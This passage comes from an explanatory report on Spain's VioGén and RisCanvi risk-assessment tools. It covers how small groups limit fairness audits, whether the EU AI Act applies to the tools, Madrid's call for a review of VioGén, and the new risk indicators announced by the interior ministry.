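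Small groups make all such findings less reliable. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) used 4,652 Catalan juvenile records and found that reliable statements about fairness in small groups were nearly impossible. In a group of 100 people of whom 66 do not reoffend, if the measured false positive rate is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 41%. An audit of foreign women in Catalan prisons would face this problem even with full access to the data, so finding no sign of bias may only mean that there were too few cases to detect it.

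### Reform and the AI Act

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act will apply to the two tools. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* classes VioGén as probably high-risk, because police use it to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Martínez Garay (2025) argues in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a study by a team in Valencia, that neither tool is AI because neither adapts after deployment. The Dutch probation organisations made the same weak argument about OxRec. RisCanvi's formula was learned from past cases, much as OxRec's was, so RisCanvi is more likely than VioGén to count as AI. If the Act covers the two tools and their design stays the same, the high-risk duties will not apply until August 2030.

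In October 2026, weeks before a general election, the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén and its algorithms because only 1% of active cases were rated as high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The low share proves little by itself, since police lower many risk levels as cases go on. But it is a reason to check whether the cut-offs reflect the danger to women or the number of officers available to protect them.

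On 1 December the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced new indicators, including digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). The ministry is drafting the new protocol after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026). The indicators could help women whose partners control them without physical violence. But a study of killings alone cannot show which signs distinguish them from the far more numerous cases in which the woman survived, so the ministry also needs to test the indicators on ordinary cases. The next government will decide whether to adopt the protocol.
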